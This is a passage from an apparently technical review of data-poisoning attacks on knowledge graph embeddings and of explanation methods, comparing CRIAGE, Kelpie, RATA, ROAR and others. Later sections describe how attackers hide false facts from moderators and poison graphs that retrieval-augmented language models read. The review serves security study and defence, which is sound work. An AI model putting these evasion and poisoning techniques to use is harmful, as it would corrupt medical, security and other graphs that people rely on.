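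With the better generator for each graph, TransE's MRR rose from 0.242 to 0.278 on FB15k-237 and from 0.433 to 0.710 on WN18. Cai and Wang compared KBGAN with the model before adversarial training, which lasted up to 5,000 more passes over the data. They had already trained that model to convergence, but they don't report results for the same number of extra passes with random negatives, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

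As with the triples that attacks add, the negatives that KBGAN's generator picks may be true. Cai and Wang warn that the hardest negatives in an incomplete graph are very likely to be true, which is partly why they draw only 20 corruptions at a time. WN18 has 40,943 entities, so a particular missing fact would appear in only about one in 2,000 sets of 20. A generative approach can therefore propose a highly plausible missing triple as true, while KBGAN trains a model to reject it and an attacker promotes it as a decoy.

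Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, used an adversary to teach a model logical rules. One example is that if a cat is a feline and a feline is an animal, a cat is an animal. They measure how badly the model breaks a rule by

violation = max(0, score of the body − score of the head)

The score of the body is the lowest score among its facts. If the model scores the two facts in the body at 5 and 4 but the conclusion at 1, the violation is 4 − 1 = 3. The adversary searches for entity vectors that maximize the violation, and training then adjusts the model to reduce it. The vectors need not belong to real entities, so the adversary's output may not correspond to any triple that someone could add to a graph.

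On FB122, a subset of Freebase that comes with ready-made rules, this training raised ComplEx's MRR from 0.641 to 0.698. Most of the gain came from test facts that follow from the rules, where MRR rose from 0.887 to 0.984. On the other test facts, it rose only from 0.329 to 0.338. In tests on artificial data, adding a symmetry rule made no difference to DistMult, because DistMult can't violate symmetry.

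Like Minervini and colleagues' method, Bhardwaj and colleagues' soft-truth attack starts by looking for a broken rule. The attacker then edits the graph to exploit it, while Minervini and colleagues correct the model and leave the graph unchanged.

### The goal matters more than the architecture

Researchers have used diffusion models for several of these purposes. DiffTSP uses one to propose missing facts. *DiffusionCom* (2025) uses diffusion to estimate how well each candidate object fits a subject and relation. *DANS-KGC* (2025) and *Diffusion-based Hierarchical Negative Sampling for Multimodal Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) use it to make negative examples, which KBGAN's generator also produces. In the second paper, the diffusion time step controls how hard an example is to reject.

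The same is true of a generator paired with a discriminator. In *Learning Structured Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs with Adversarial Learning Framework*, Zeng, Liu and Zheng (2020) trained a generator to produce the vector of a triple's missing element. Their generator can complete the graph after training, while KBGAN's generator is used only to help train the discriminator.

CRIAGE's inverter is half of an autoencoder, and SAIL is a kind of autoencoder. But the inverter wasn't trained on which objects suit a subject and relation, so it can return "has gender" for a triple about Amsterdam. SAIL's decoder learned to reproduce whole graphs, and so learned which entities and relations belong together. Language models can also be used either to attack a graph or to generate facts. LLMAtKGE uses one to pick a damaging edit, and GenSPARQL uses one to supply a missing value.

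A small change to its training goal would turn KBGAN's generator into an attack method. Each generated triple would be added to the graph as a true fact, and the generator would be rewarded according to how much a target's score fell after retraining. The network and the learning rule could stay the same. Computing each reward would require either a full retraining or an estimate like CRIAGE's, so the attack might be slow.

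A method's architecture still affects which triples it is likely to produce. A model that has learned to generate plausible graphs would probably need a strong reward to generate a triple such as "Amsterdam is a gender", so an attacker who wanted believable additions might prefer to start from such a model.

Generated errors can also worsen a model's predictions, so harm doesn't distinguish adversarial additions from generated facts either. Guan and colleagues found that DiffTSP did slightly worse when it added triples over more steps, which they attribute to an accumulation of wrong triples. Using its earlier proposals as context still helped on balance, since its combined score for precision and recall on CFamily fell from 0.635 to 0.585 without them. If someone added the wrong proposals to a graph and retrained an embedding model on it, some true facts could rank lower even though no attacker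 had targeted them.

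## Do adversarial edits explain predictions and expose errors?

An embedding model ranks answers without explaining them, and a user can't tell from a list of 200 numbers why Italian ranks first among Mira's possible languages. A deletion attack might show why. If Italian loses first place after someone removes (Mira, lives in, Lugano) and retrains the model, the prediction presumably depended on that fact.

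Pezeshkpour and colleagues designed CRIAGE-Remove to explain predictions, and they treat the fact it selects as the explanation. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose deletions using attribution scores that were also originally developed to explain predictions.

### The rules behind CRIAGE's deletions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran CRIAGE-Remove on YAGO3-10 and summarised the chosen facts for each relation. For a target (a, R, b) and a removed fact (c, R₂, b), they looked for a fact linking a to c. Together these form a two-step rule:

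R₁(a, c) and R₂(c, b) ⇒ R(a, b)

They kept the patterns that appeared more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Model | Linking fact | Removed fact | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | a is connected to c | c is connected to b | a is connected to b |
| Both | a is located in c | c is located in b | a is located in b |
| Both | a is affiliated to c | c is located in b | a was born in b |
| Both | a is married to c | c has child b | a has child b |
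| DistMult | a plays for c | c is located in b | a was born in b |
| DistMult | a deals with c | c participated in b | a participated in b |
| DistMult | a is affiliated to c | c is located in b | a died in b |
| DistMult | a is located in c | c has capital b | a is located in b |
| ConvE | a influences c | c influences b | a influences b |
| ConvE | a is located in c | c has neighbour b | a is located in b |
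| ConvE | a has capital c | c is located in b | a exports b |
| ConvE | a has adviser c | c graduated from b | a graduated from b |

Some of these rules are false. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call ConvE's use of neighbours incorrect. For example, Lyon is in France, which borders Germany, but Lyon isn't in Germany. DistMult's rule about capitals fails in the same way, since Lyon isn't in Paris. ConvE's rule about exports requires b to be both a place and a product. These cases don't count against CRIAGE, because a false rule can still accurately describe a model.

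CRIAGE's rules for DistMult also agree with earlier work. The 2014 paper that introduced DistMult extracted rules directly from the model's relation vectors. Pezeshkpour and colleagues list four of those rules, and all four are among the eight that CRIAGE found for DistMult. (Their text reverses this, implying that the older method found all of CRIAGE's rules.) The older method depends on DistMult's structure, while CRIAGE also works on ConvE.

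But a pattern can be frequent because of the graph rather than the model. CRIAGE-Remove considers only facts with the same object as the target. If the target is that Henriette has a child, Violante, there will often be few other facts with Violante as their object besides her father's "has child" triple. Almost any method of choosing a neighbour would then produce the rule about married parents. Extracting rules from randomly chosen neighbours would show how many of the 12 depend on the model, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

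The search for two-step rules also leaves out simpler evidence, such as the near-duplicate "plays for" and "is affiliated to" triples. The table includes no predictions of either relation.

### Explaining a prediction without the model

In *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt use rules to find the fact. A program called AnyBURL spends 100 seconds learning short rules from the training graph and gives each rule a confidence, the share of its predictions that are correct.

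The next step is abductive reasoning, which works backwards from an observation to the facts that would explain it. For each target, the program finds the rules that predict it from facts in the graph and picks the one with the highest confidence. The facts that satisfy this rule's conditions are the explanation. The attacker deletes one of them, choosing at random if there are two.

| Prediction | Explanation | Rule's confidence |
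|---|---|---|
| Sawashiro has Japanese nationality | She was born in Tokyo, and Tokyo is in Japan | 0.76 |
| Cheese contains carbohydrate | Milk contains carbohydrate | 0.86 |
| "Breakable" is a related form of "break" | "Break" is a related form of "breakable" | 0.92 |

None of this requires the model's vectors, architecture or loss function. Betz and colleagues compared the attack with the attribution scores on 100 targets ranked first, averaging five runs. They also retrained each model without edits. The table shows the targets' MRR after one deletion per target. The attribution column gives the result for the most damaging of six scores, chosen after the results were known.

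| Graph and model | No edits | Random neighbour | Best attribution score | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

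The rules performed as well as the attribution scores, to within 0.01. For additions, they did more damage than any attribution score on WN18RR and slightly less than the best one on FB15k-237.

Betz and colleagues conclude that symbolic rules can partly explain embedding models. The evidence is strong for the symmetry rule, which finds the mirrored triples in WN18RR. On FB15k-237, where the rules are more varied, the evidence that models rely on them is weak, because the deletions lowered MRR by only 0.04 to 0.05 more than retraining alone did.

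*From Latent to Lucid* (2024) also expresses explanations as rules and facts, but it starts from the vectors. It finds entities with similar vectors and looks for structures that their neighbourhoods share. This requires no retraining.

### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. Suppose the model ranks Italian first for (Mira, speaks, ?). A necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts about Mira whose removal would make the model rank another language first. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts about her that, if copied to other people, would make the model rank Italian first for them too.

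Their program, Kelpie, searches for both kinds and can combine up to four facts. It first keeps the 20 facts that link Mira most closely to the predicted answer. To test a set of facts, it makes two copies of Mira, each with a new random vector. It trains one copy on all her facts and the other on all but that set, keeping every other vector frozen. The difference between Italian's ranks for the two copies estimates the effect of deleting the set. Training one vector takes far less time than retraining the model, and comparing two copies cancels some of the random variation.

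For sufficient explanations, Kelpie copies the facts to ten random entities and averages

(rank before − rank after) / (rank before − 1)

If Italian rises from rank 41 to rank 5 for one of them, the value is 36/40, or 0.9. Kelpie accepts a set of facts when the average exceeds 0.9.

Rossi and colleagues tested necessary explanations by deleting them and retraining the whole model. The table shows the percentage of 100 originally correct ComplEx predictions that no longer ranked first.

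| Graph | CRIAGE | Zhang and colleagues | Kelpie, one fact | Kelpie, up to four | Kelpie's average number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 3 | 54 | 58 | 85 | 3.40 |
| WN18 | 5 | 80 | 68 | 91 | 3.39 |
| FB15k-237 | 9 | 34 | 44 | 59 | 3.83 |
| WN18RR | 18 | 75 | 70 | 98 | 3.16 |
| YAGO3-10 | 5 | 81 | 87 | 96 | 2.27 |

When it deleted a single fact, Kelpie did about as well as the 2019 attack by Zhang and colleagues. Its advantage came from deleting more facts. On WN18RR, Kelpie removed three facts, which can be nearly all the training data about an entity, since the average entity appears in about four training triples. The comparison doesn't include random deletions of the same number of facts, which would show how much Kelpie's choice of facts mattered.

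CRIAGE probably does poorly because it deletes a fact about the predicted answer, and answers such as countries have so many facts that losing one hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues' attack did far better here than in Betz and colleagues' tests, where it barely affected ComplEx on WN18RR. Rossi and colleagues wrote their own version, which apparently considers every fact that mentions the subject, including the mirrored triple that the original attack excludes.

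Rossi and colleagues also checked whether the explanations contained unnecessary facts, by deleting only a random part of each one. The effect on Hits@1 shrank by 39 to 76 per cent, depending on the model and graph, which they take as proof that most explanations are minimal. But if every fact in an explanation were needed, the effect should have shrunk by close to 100 per cent. If one fact produced the whole effect, a random part would include it about half the time, and the effect would shrink by about 50 per cent. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, where explanations averaged nearly four facts, it shrank by 39 per cent, so many of these explanations probably contained facts that weren't needed.

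The sufficient explanations were usually shorter. On WN18, copying one fact made ComplEx give the same answer for 95 per cent of the other entities. On FB15k-237, copying an average of 2.5 facts did so for only 38 per cent.

In *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, Kondylakis repeated the experiments for ten combinations of model, graph and explanation type and got similar numbers. Rossi and colleagues had suggested which experiments to repeat, because the full set would have taken more than four months.

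### Weighing effect against length

An explanation that uses four facts will usually change a prediction more than one that uses a single fact, but it is harder to understand. In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues therefore judge explanations on two goals, a large effect and few facts. One explanation beats another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. If deleting one fact lowers a prediction's rank by 15 places and deleting two lowers it by 30, neither explanation is better.

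They compared methods on 50 test triples that ComplEx ranked first in FB15k-237, deleting all the explanations together and retraining.

| Method | Average number of facts | Average fall in rank | MRR | Still in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie, up to four facts | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 80% |
| Kelpie, one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 78% |
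| Rules | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 96% |

Lonardi and colleagues prefer the average fall in rank to MRR because it gives a fall from 2 to 3 the same weight as a fall from 1 to 2. But one extreme case can distort the average, and a single triple accounts for most of CRIAGE's. By this measure, Zhang and colleagues' attack beats the one-fact version of Kelpie, but only by one place in total across all 50 triples, and it does worse on MRR.

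Kelpie's deletions removed 28 per cent of predictions from first place in Lonardi and colleagues' test, compared with 59 per cent in Rossi and colleagues' test on the same model and graph. Lonardi and colleagues had changed ComplEx's training settings because its validation loss rose during training under the original settings. The gap is too large to come from the small samples alone, so an explanation's effect seems to depend heavily on how the model was trained.

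They also point out a weakness in Kelpie's test for sufficiency. Strictly, a set of facts is sufficient if a model trained on them alone makes the same prediction, but a handful of triples is too little to train on. Kelpie instead copies the facts to other entities, which is a workable substitute but can miss part of the reason. Suppose the graph places Paris in Île-de-France, Île-de-France in France, and France in Europe. The whole chain explains why Paris is a European city, but Kelpie can copy only the first fact, since the others don't mention Paris.

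Additions can also serve as explanations. Lonardi and colleagues define a latent explanation as a plausible but unobserved triple that would change a prediction if added to the graph. For example, (France, neighbour of, Italy) should strengthen the prediction that France is in Europe and weaken the prediction that it is in Asia. Their experiments cover only deletions, so they don't test whether latent explanations are useful.

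### When either of two facts is enough

Suppose Mira lives in Lugano and went to school in Bellinzona, both in Italian-speaking Switzerland. Either fact alone is enough for the model to rank Italian first. She also works with Joe, which slightly affects the score. The numbers below are invented. The scores of the strongest competing answers stay at 6.8, 6.1 and 5.9.

| Facts deleted | Score of Italian | Rank |
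|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 1 |
| Home in Lugano | 7.2 | 1 |
| School in Bellinzona | 7.1 | 1 |
| Work with Joe | 7.0 | 1 |
| Home and school | 5.2 | 4 |

Deleting one fact at a time would identify the triple about Joe as the explanation, because it has the largest individual influence. But the model still makes the prediction without that triple, and stops only when both Swiss facts are deleted. A fact with little individual influence can therefore still matter to a prediction.

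This happens in real graphs. In Rossi and colleagues' tests, a model predicted that the town of Penarth is in Wales. The single-fact methods deleted the fact that it is in South Wales, and the prediction didn't change. Kelpie deleted that fact along with the facts placing Penarth in Glamorgan and the Vale of Glamorgan, and the model then gave another answer. Betz and colleagues deleted one explanation after another and found that Sawashiro's nationality also follows from her living in Tokyo and from a triple that describes her as a Japanese voice actor. They found many such cases in FB15k-237, as Bhardwaj and colleagues had suspected.

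Kelpie can test pairs of facts, but it starts with those whose facts matter most individually. It measures each fact's effect by rank, so in Mira's case all three facts count as having no effect and the ordering doesn't help. With 20 facts to combine, there are 190 pairs and 4,845 sets of four. Kelpie also stops at the first explanation that meets its threshold, so it might return Mira's home as a sufficient explanation and omit her school, which would also be sufficient.

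### Changes that the deletion didn't cause

Retraining can change a prediction even when nobody edits the graph. In Betz and colleagues' tests on FB15k-237, 20 to 24 per cent of the targets' queries lost first place after retraining without edits, compared with 27 to 32 per cent after the rule-based deletions. At least three-quarters of the losses after a deletion would therefore probably have happened anyway. A user who deleted one fact, retrained once and saw the answer change would have little reason to blame that fact. The user would need to retrain several times with the fact and several times without it to separate the effect of the deletion from that of retraining. The problem is minor on WN18RR, where at most 3 per cent of queries lost first place without edits and about 80 per cent or more did after the deletions.

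The evaluation can also make a fact look like a reason for a prediction when it isn't. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, the program removed the deleted triples from the filter after each attack. Suppose the model scores French higher than Italian for Mira, but the filter leaves French out of the ranking because the graph already lists it. If an attacker deletes (Mira, speaks, French) and the filter no longer covers it, Italian drops to second place even if no score has changed, which makes the French triple look like evidence for Italian.

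The program also dropped all test triples except the targets from the filter, which let more true answers count as competitors. Betz and colleagues applied the altered filter without retraining the model, and MRR fell from 1.00 to 0.756. With both the altered filter and the attack, it fell to 0.619, so nearly two-thirds of the total drop came from the altered filter.

In their tests, they kept the original filter and changed it only by adding the triples that an attack had inserted. Random additions then lowered ComplEx's MRR on FB15k-237 to 0.86, compared with 0.66 in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests. The filter therefore probably caused more than half of that earlier drop, and unstable rankings probably caused the rest. The large effects of deletions on WN18RR hardly changed.

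### What a person would accept as a reason

Kelpie explained the prediction that the actor Utpal Dutt was Indian with four facts: he lived in Kolkata, believed in Hinduism, and had Indian and Bengali ethnicity. Copying these facts to other people made the model predict that they were Indian too. The explanation may describe the model correctly even though few people would accept religion as a reason for assigning a nationality. Rossi and colleagues argue that such cases are useful because they teach users when not to trust a model, for example if it relied on Barack Obama's left-handedness to predict that he is American.

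Experts may also prefer explanations that connect several facts. *eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) gives an example from a materials graph, where a model predicts that the solvent for the compound BEMHUX is dichloromethane. Kelpie explains this with single facts about the compound's properties. According to Sun and colleagues, a materials expert would prefer a path, such as one through BEMHIL, a compound that appears in the same paper as BEMHUX and uses that solvent.

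Sun and colleagues' program finds paths of up to three steps between the two entities and keeps those that match reliable rules. It then picks the facts that the most rules, and the most reliable ones, depend on, and shows each fact with its path. They report that this improved on the best existing method's explanations by about 20 per cent on two measures. But they test an explanation by deleting only the chosen facts, because deleting whole paths would change the graph too much. This test can show that a fact mattered to the model, but not that the model used the path.

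Neither kind of explanation establishes real-world causes. Lonardi and colleagues point out that if adding an interaction between two drugs raises a treatment's score, only laboratory experiments can show whether the treatment works better.

### Looking for errors in the graph

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used CRIAGE to look for false facts. They reasoned that a false fact is likely to be inconsistent with the facts around it, and so should have the least influence on the scores the model gives those facts.

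To test this, they took 100 random training triples and added one false triple with the same object to the neighbourhood of each. They retrained DistMult on the altered graph, then picked, for each original triple, the neighbour that influenced it least. The table shows how often that neighbour was the planted error, and how often the error was among the two least influential.

| Method | Random subject and relation: first choice | Random subject and relation: first two | Random subject only: first choice | Random subject only: first two |
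|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.7% | 39.4% | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Lowest score | 16% | 37% | 26% | 47% |
| CRIAGE | 42% | 62% | 55% | 76% |

CRIAGE clearly did better than picking the triple with the lowest score. But a random choice succeeded 19.7 per cent of the time, which implies that a typical neighbourhood had only about five candidates to search.

The stated reasoning doesn't fully explain the result. An error can have a strong influence, as CRIAGE-Add shows by lowering a target's score with one absurd triple. The formula keeps the sign of the influence, so an error whose deletion would raise the target's score has a negative influence and ranks below a fact with no effect. CRIAGE may therefore have found errors that lowered the target's score, not only errors that had little effect on it.

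True facts can have little influence too. For the triple (Mira, lives in, Lugano), the fact that a bank is headquartered in Lugano is correct but probably irrelevant. A true fact with a close substitute also has little influence, so a deletion test can miss that it is good evidence, and CRIAGE could flag it as false.

The test avoids much of this difficulty by assuming that each neighbourhood contains exactly one error. CRIAGE always picks a triple, so in a real graph it would flag one even in neighbourhoods where every fact is true. If 5 of 100 neighbourhoods contained an error and CRIAGE found it 55 per cent of the time, it would flag 100 triples, of which fewer than three would be false. A usable detector would need a threshold below which a triple counts as suspicious, and a test on graphs where most neighbourhoods have no error. The later comparisons by Rossi and colleagues and by Lonardi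 and colleagues don't show how well CRIAGE would detect errors in such graphs, because they test only its choice of the most influential fact.

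## Would the attacks work outside the benchmarks, and what defends against them?

A method that reliably found planted errors would stop many attacks before they had any effect, but most experiments so far have not checked for such errors. The attacker could usually read the model's vectors and edit the training graph freely. The researchers then retrained the model immediately, with no other changes to the graph. Any of these conditions could fail in a graph that people maintain and use.

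### What an outsider can learn

Zhao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the vectors and the target triples. In an online recommender, for example, nobody knows when the model is trained which user-item pairs will matter. The objection about targets is weaker for an attacker with a definite aim, such as hiding one product.

An attack can also be effective without access to the model's vectors. The rule-based attack in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* used only the training graph, and its deletions did as much damage as those chosen with the best attribution scores. An attacker who can download the graph can also train a model on it.

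In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit triples to a prediction service and read a plausibility score for each. Only the order of the scores matters, so the attacker learns just as much if the service converts them to values between 0 and 1. In the experiments, they took the scores from a model they had trained on the whole training graph, not from a real service. A real attacker would need 272,115 queries to score every training triple in FB15k-237, which a service might not allow.

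The damage was modest for the number of edits. Corrupting 5,442 triples, or 2 per cent of FB15k-237, lowered ComplEx's MRR by 4.0 per cent in the most harmful score group, compared with 3.2 per cent for random corruption. The largest loss in the study was 44.5 per cent, for the DualE model on WN18RR with 6 per cent of the triples corrupted, but random corruption also caused a loss of 30.9 per cent for that model.

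A private graph is harder to attack, but its owner may let users query it. In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023), Xi, Du and colleagues describe how an attacker could copy part of such a graph by starting with a few known entities, asking what each relation links them to, and repeating the process with the answers. They left this for later work. *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (2025) studies how to steal graphs through query interfaces.

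### Getting false facts in and keeping them there

Anyone can edit Wikidata, and vandalism in open graphs, which researchers have studied for years, shows that people can insert false facts. For an attack to work, those facts must also survive until someone trains a model on them. Memariani and colleagues cite vandalism as a reason for their work but give no figures for how many false edits reviewers miss, or how long such edits last. They tested their attack on copies of benchmark graphs, where nobody reviews edits.

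An attacker may not need to edit the graph directly. Programs build many graphs by extracting facts from text, so publishing a false text may be enough. Xi and colleagues point out that security companies must take in new threat reports quickly, often from open sources. Maintainers of medical graphs rely more on curated sources, but they increasingly need third-party data as the graphs grow. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigated whether someone could use a language model to corrupt graphs built from medical papers. Researchers use such graphs to check discoveries and generate hypotheses, so a false fact could misdirect their work.

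An attacker who publishes false text can add facts to a knowledge graph much more easily than delete them, since a false paper can't easily remove a fact that other papers support. *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs* (Banerjee, Chu and colleagues, 2021) leaves out deletions because earlier work on other graphs found them very easy to detect. These obstacles matter because many of the most damaging benchmark attacks were deletions. On WN18RR, for example, Bhardwaj and colleagues' single deletions did far more harm than their single additions, though their symmetry attack did substantial damage with two additions per target.

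The edits then have no effect until the owner retrains the model. Meanwhile, other contributors may add true facts about the same entities, which would dilute the edits' effect. Benchmark experiments leave out this dilution. In the averaging calculation for TransE, a false triple moves an entity with two other triples a third of the way towards the wrong position. If ten true triples that agree with those two arrive before retraining, the false one moves the entity only a thirteenth of the way.

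Retraining also makes the result of a single attack hard to predict, because some answers change even when nobody has edited the graph. An attacker could therefore succeed or fail by luck, and the graph's owner couldn't infer an attack from one changed answer.

### How well can an attacker hide an edit?

A moderator could use a trained model to reject implausible additions. Banerjee and colleagues therefore define the exposure risk of an added triple as

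risk = 1 − plausibility

where the model supplies the plausibility. Their attacker tries to lower the target's score as far as possible while keeping the total risk within a budget.

CRIAGE's formula suggests why this is difficult. In the formula, an added triple pulls on the object's vector with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the triple. If the moderator uses the same probability, the pull equals the risk, so halving the risk halves the pull. To do the same damage, the attacker then has to add more triples or find ones that pull in a better direction.

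Banerjee and colleagues search for such triples with a reinforcement-learning program called RATA. It uses separate neural networks to choose a subject, then a relation, then an object, so on FB15k it compares about 31,000 options per triple instead of 300 billion. It can add up to 50 triples in one trial, and at the end it receives a reward that depends on how far the target's score fell. The reward is also larger when RATA adds more triples, because spreading a fixed budget over more of them makes each one less risky.

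The table shows MRR for 100 targets that the model had rated highly plausible. RATA's budgets are percentages of the total risk of the earlier attacks' additions.

| Graph and model | Before | Zhang and colleagues | CRIAGE | RATA, 70% | RATA, 80% | RATA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.33 | 0.27 | – | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| FB15k, DistMult | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
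| WN18, TransE | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| WN18, DistMult | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With 80 per cent of the risk, RATA matched or slightly beat the 2019 attack by Zhang and colleagues. It didn't quite match CRIAGE against DistMult even with the full budget.

But an attack with 80 per cent of the risk of a conspicuous one may still be conspicuous. Suppose the earlier attack adds eight absurd triples, each with a plausibility of 0.05 and so a risk of 0.95. Their total risk is 7.6, and 80 per cent of that is 6.08, enough for six equally absurd triples. Banerjee and colleagues tested no budget below 70 per cent, so the results don't show how much damage an attacker could do with additions that a moderator would probably accept. They also tried limiting the risk of the single riskiest triple, which is closer to how a moderator would review edits one by one, and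 report similar results, again at 70 per cent or more.

RATA also needs a lot of feedback, because it runs 100 trials per target. The paper defines the reward as depending on the target's score after training on the edited graph, and describes no shortcut for that training. An attacker with a copy of the graph could run the trials privately, but one without a copy would have to submit 100 sets of false facts to the real graph and wait for retraining each time.

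*MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that promotes a false fact by adding paths of connected facts that suggest it. The attacker can't see the model. The paper concludes from a theoretical analysis that success depends on how plausible the triples on the path are, so the attack searches for plausible paths that also satisfy semantic constraints and leave the model's other predictions intact. The paper reports that the attack worked against six models.

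The poor results of Bhardwaj and colleagues' composition attacks, which favoured implausible connecting entities, fit this conclusion.

### Attacks on systems that answer longer questions

Link prediction fills in one missing entity, but a security analyst might ask a question that takes several steps, such as how to stop the malware that targets the program BusyBox and launches denial-of-service attacks. To answer, a reasoning system has to find malware linked to both and then follow another relation to a remedy. The systems that Xi and colleagues attacked do this with vectors, using one learned function to follow a relation and another to combine conditions.

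In the main version of the attack, called ROAR, the attacker chooses a trigger and the answer they want the system to give to every query that contains it, such as every query about vulnerabilities in Google Chrome. The attacker trains a substitute system on part of the graph and calculates how the vectors near the trigger would have to change to produce that answer. A search then picks false facts that should move the vectors that way. To keep the facts plausible, the search links two entities with a relation only if the graph already has that relation between entities of the same two categories.

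An attacker can also leave the graph unchanged and plant misleading evidence. For example, a malware author might give a program an extra behaviour so that the analyst includes that behaviour in the query.

The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared among the top five (Hits@5). The adapted attack is the more effective of two link-prediction attacks that Xi and colleagues modified for this task.

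| Query | Before | Adapted attack | ROAR, false facts | ROAR, misleading evidence | ROAR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

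Accuracy on other queries fell by at most 0.05. With both methods combined, 50 to 100 false facts and one or two pieces of misleading evidence were enough for nearly the full effect. A hundred facts are about 0.01 per cent of the 996,000 in the cybersecurity graph. Adding 200 false facts made some attacks less effective, probably because the search picks each fact separately and the facts can interfere with one another.

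The highest figure, 0.97, is for treatments, where the attacker's answer to queries about a sore throat was "throat lozenges". That is a reasonable suggestion, so the result doesn't show that the attack could promote a dangerous drug. The Freebase test is more convincing on this point. Its trigger was the degree "Doctor of Medicine", the attacker's answer was *The Communist Manifesto*, and false facts alone raised Hits@5 from 0 to 0.62.

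Xi and colleagues also varied how much of the graph the attacker knew. By default, the substitute system used 70 per cent of the cybersecurity graph and half of each of the others. In the Freebase test, reducing the known share from 100 to 50 per cent lowered Hits@5 by less than 0.15, but the attack became much weaker below 30 per cent. The known facts were a random sample of the real graph. A real attacker might know the public parts well but none of the private parts, which could be a greater handicap.

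The type of model mattered more. When the substitute used a different type of embedding from the real system, false facts raised Hits@5 by 0.14 instead of 0.50 for vulnerabilities, and by 0.50 instead of 0.76 for treatments. The attack does transfer between models, as Xi and colleagues conclude, but false facts alone lost between a third and nearly three-quarters of their effect across the four medical and security queries.

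Some systems may hardly react to a damaged graph. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* examines neural models that use a graph to help answer questions or recommend items. These models performed as well as before on graphs whose structure and meaning had been changed substantially, sometimes with only simple heuristics. An attacker might therefore do little harm to such a model, but its owner also couldn't take steady accuracy as a sign that the graph was intact.

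### Graphs that language models read

Many programs now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up facts and give them to a language model along with the user's question. If the facts come from a knowledge graph, the model can use them without being retrained, so a false fact can affect answers as soon as it enters the graph. Removing it ends the effect.

The attacker also does not need to predict how training will move any vectors. To make the program answer that Mira speaks Spanish, the attacker can add that triple directly, but in a link prediction benchmark the filter would make this useless. The attacker's difficulty with the program is getting it to retrieve the false fact and getting the language model to use that fact instead of any conflicting ones.

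*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) covers two such programs, GraphRAG and LightRAG, which use a language model to build a graph from documents. It tests them against an existing attack designed for programs that retrieve plain text. For each question, a language model wrote a short passage containing a wrong answer, and the attacker added five copies, each with the question attached. The tests used about 300 questions in each of four sets, three of them on geography, medicine and cybersecurity.

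The attack was less effective than against plain-text retrieval. The experiments didn't include a version that optimises the exact wording, because GraphRAG often paraphrases or shortens text when it builds the graph. The underlying language model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, so success rates may differ with current models. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examines corrupted graphs that AI agents consult when they reason.

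### Filtering suspicious facts

*Biomedical Knowledge Graph Refinement with Embedding and Logic Rules* (2020) defined a task called poisoning triplet detection, although Banerjee and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet studied defences against attacks on knowledge graphs. The 2020 paper planted false links in part of a COVID-19 graph and tried to find them by combining embeddings with logical rules. That part had 376,505 links among 3,000 entities, or about 125 per entity, so it provided far more evidence for checking a fact than WN18RR does. The planted links also did not come from an attack designed to avoid detection.

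*Mind The Margins*, by Memariani and colleagues, describes other researchers' filter, which uses reinforcement learning. Programs called agents learn to identify noisy triples and remove them before the embedding model is trained. The paper classes this as work on noisy data and discusses it separately from attacks. The difference matters because accidental errors are usually unrelated to one another, while an attacker can add false facts that support each other, like the steps of a path in MaSS.

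Xi and colleagues tested a filter against an attack. The filter measures how well each fact fits the vectors and removes the facts that fit worst. The table shows Hits@5 for the correct answers to ordinary queries, which the attack doesn't target.

| Facts removed | Software vulnerability | Diagnosis | Freebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

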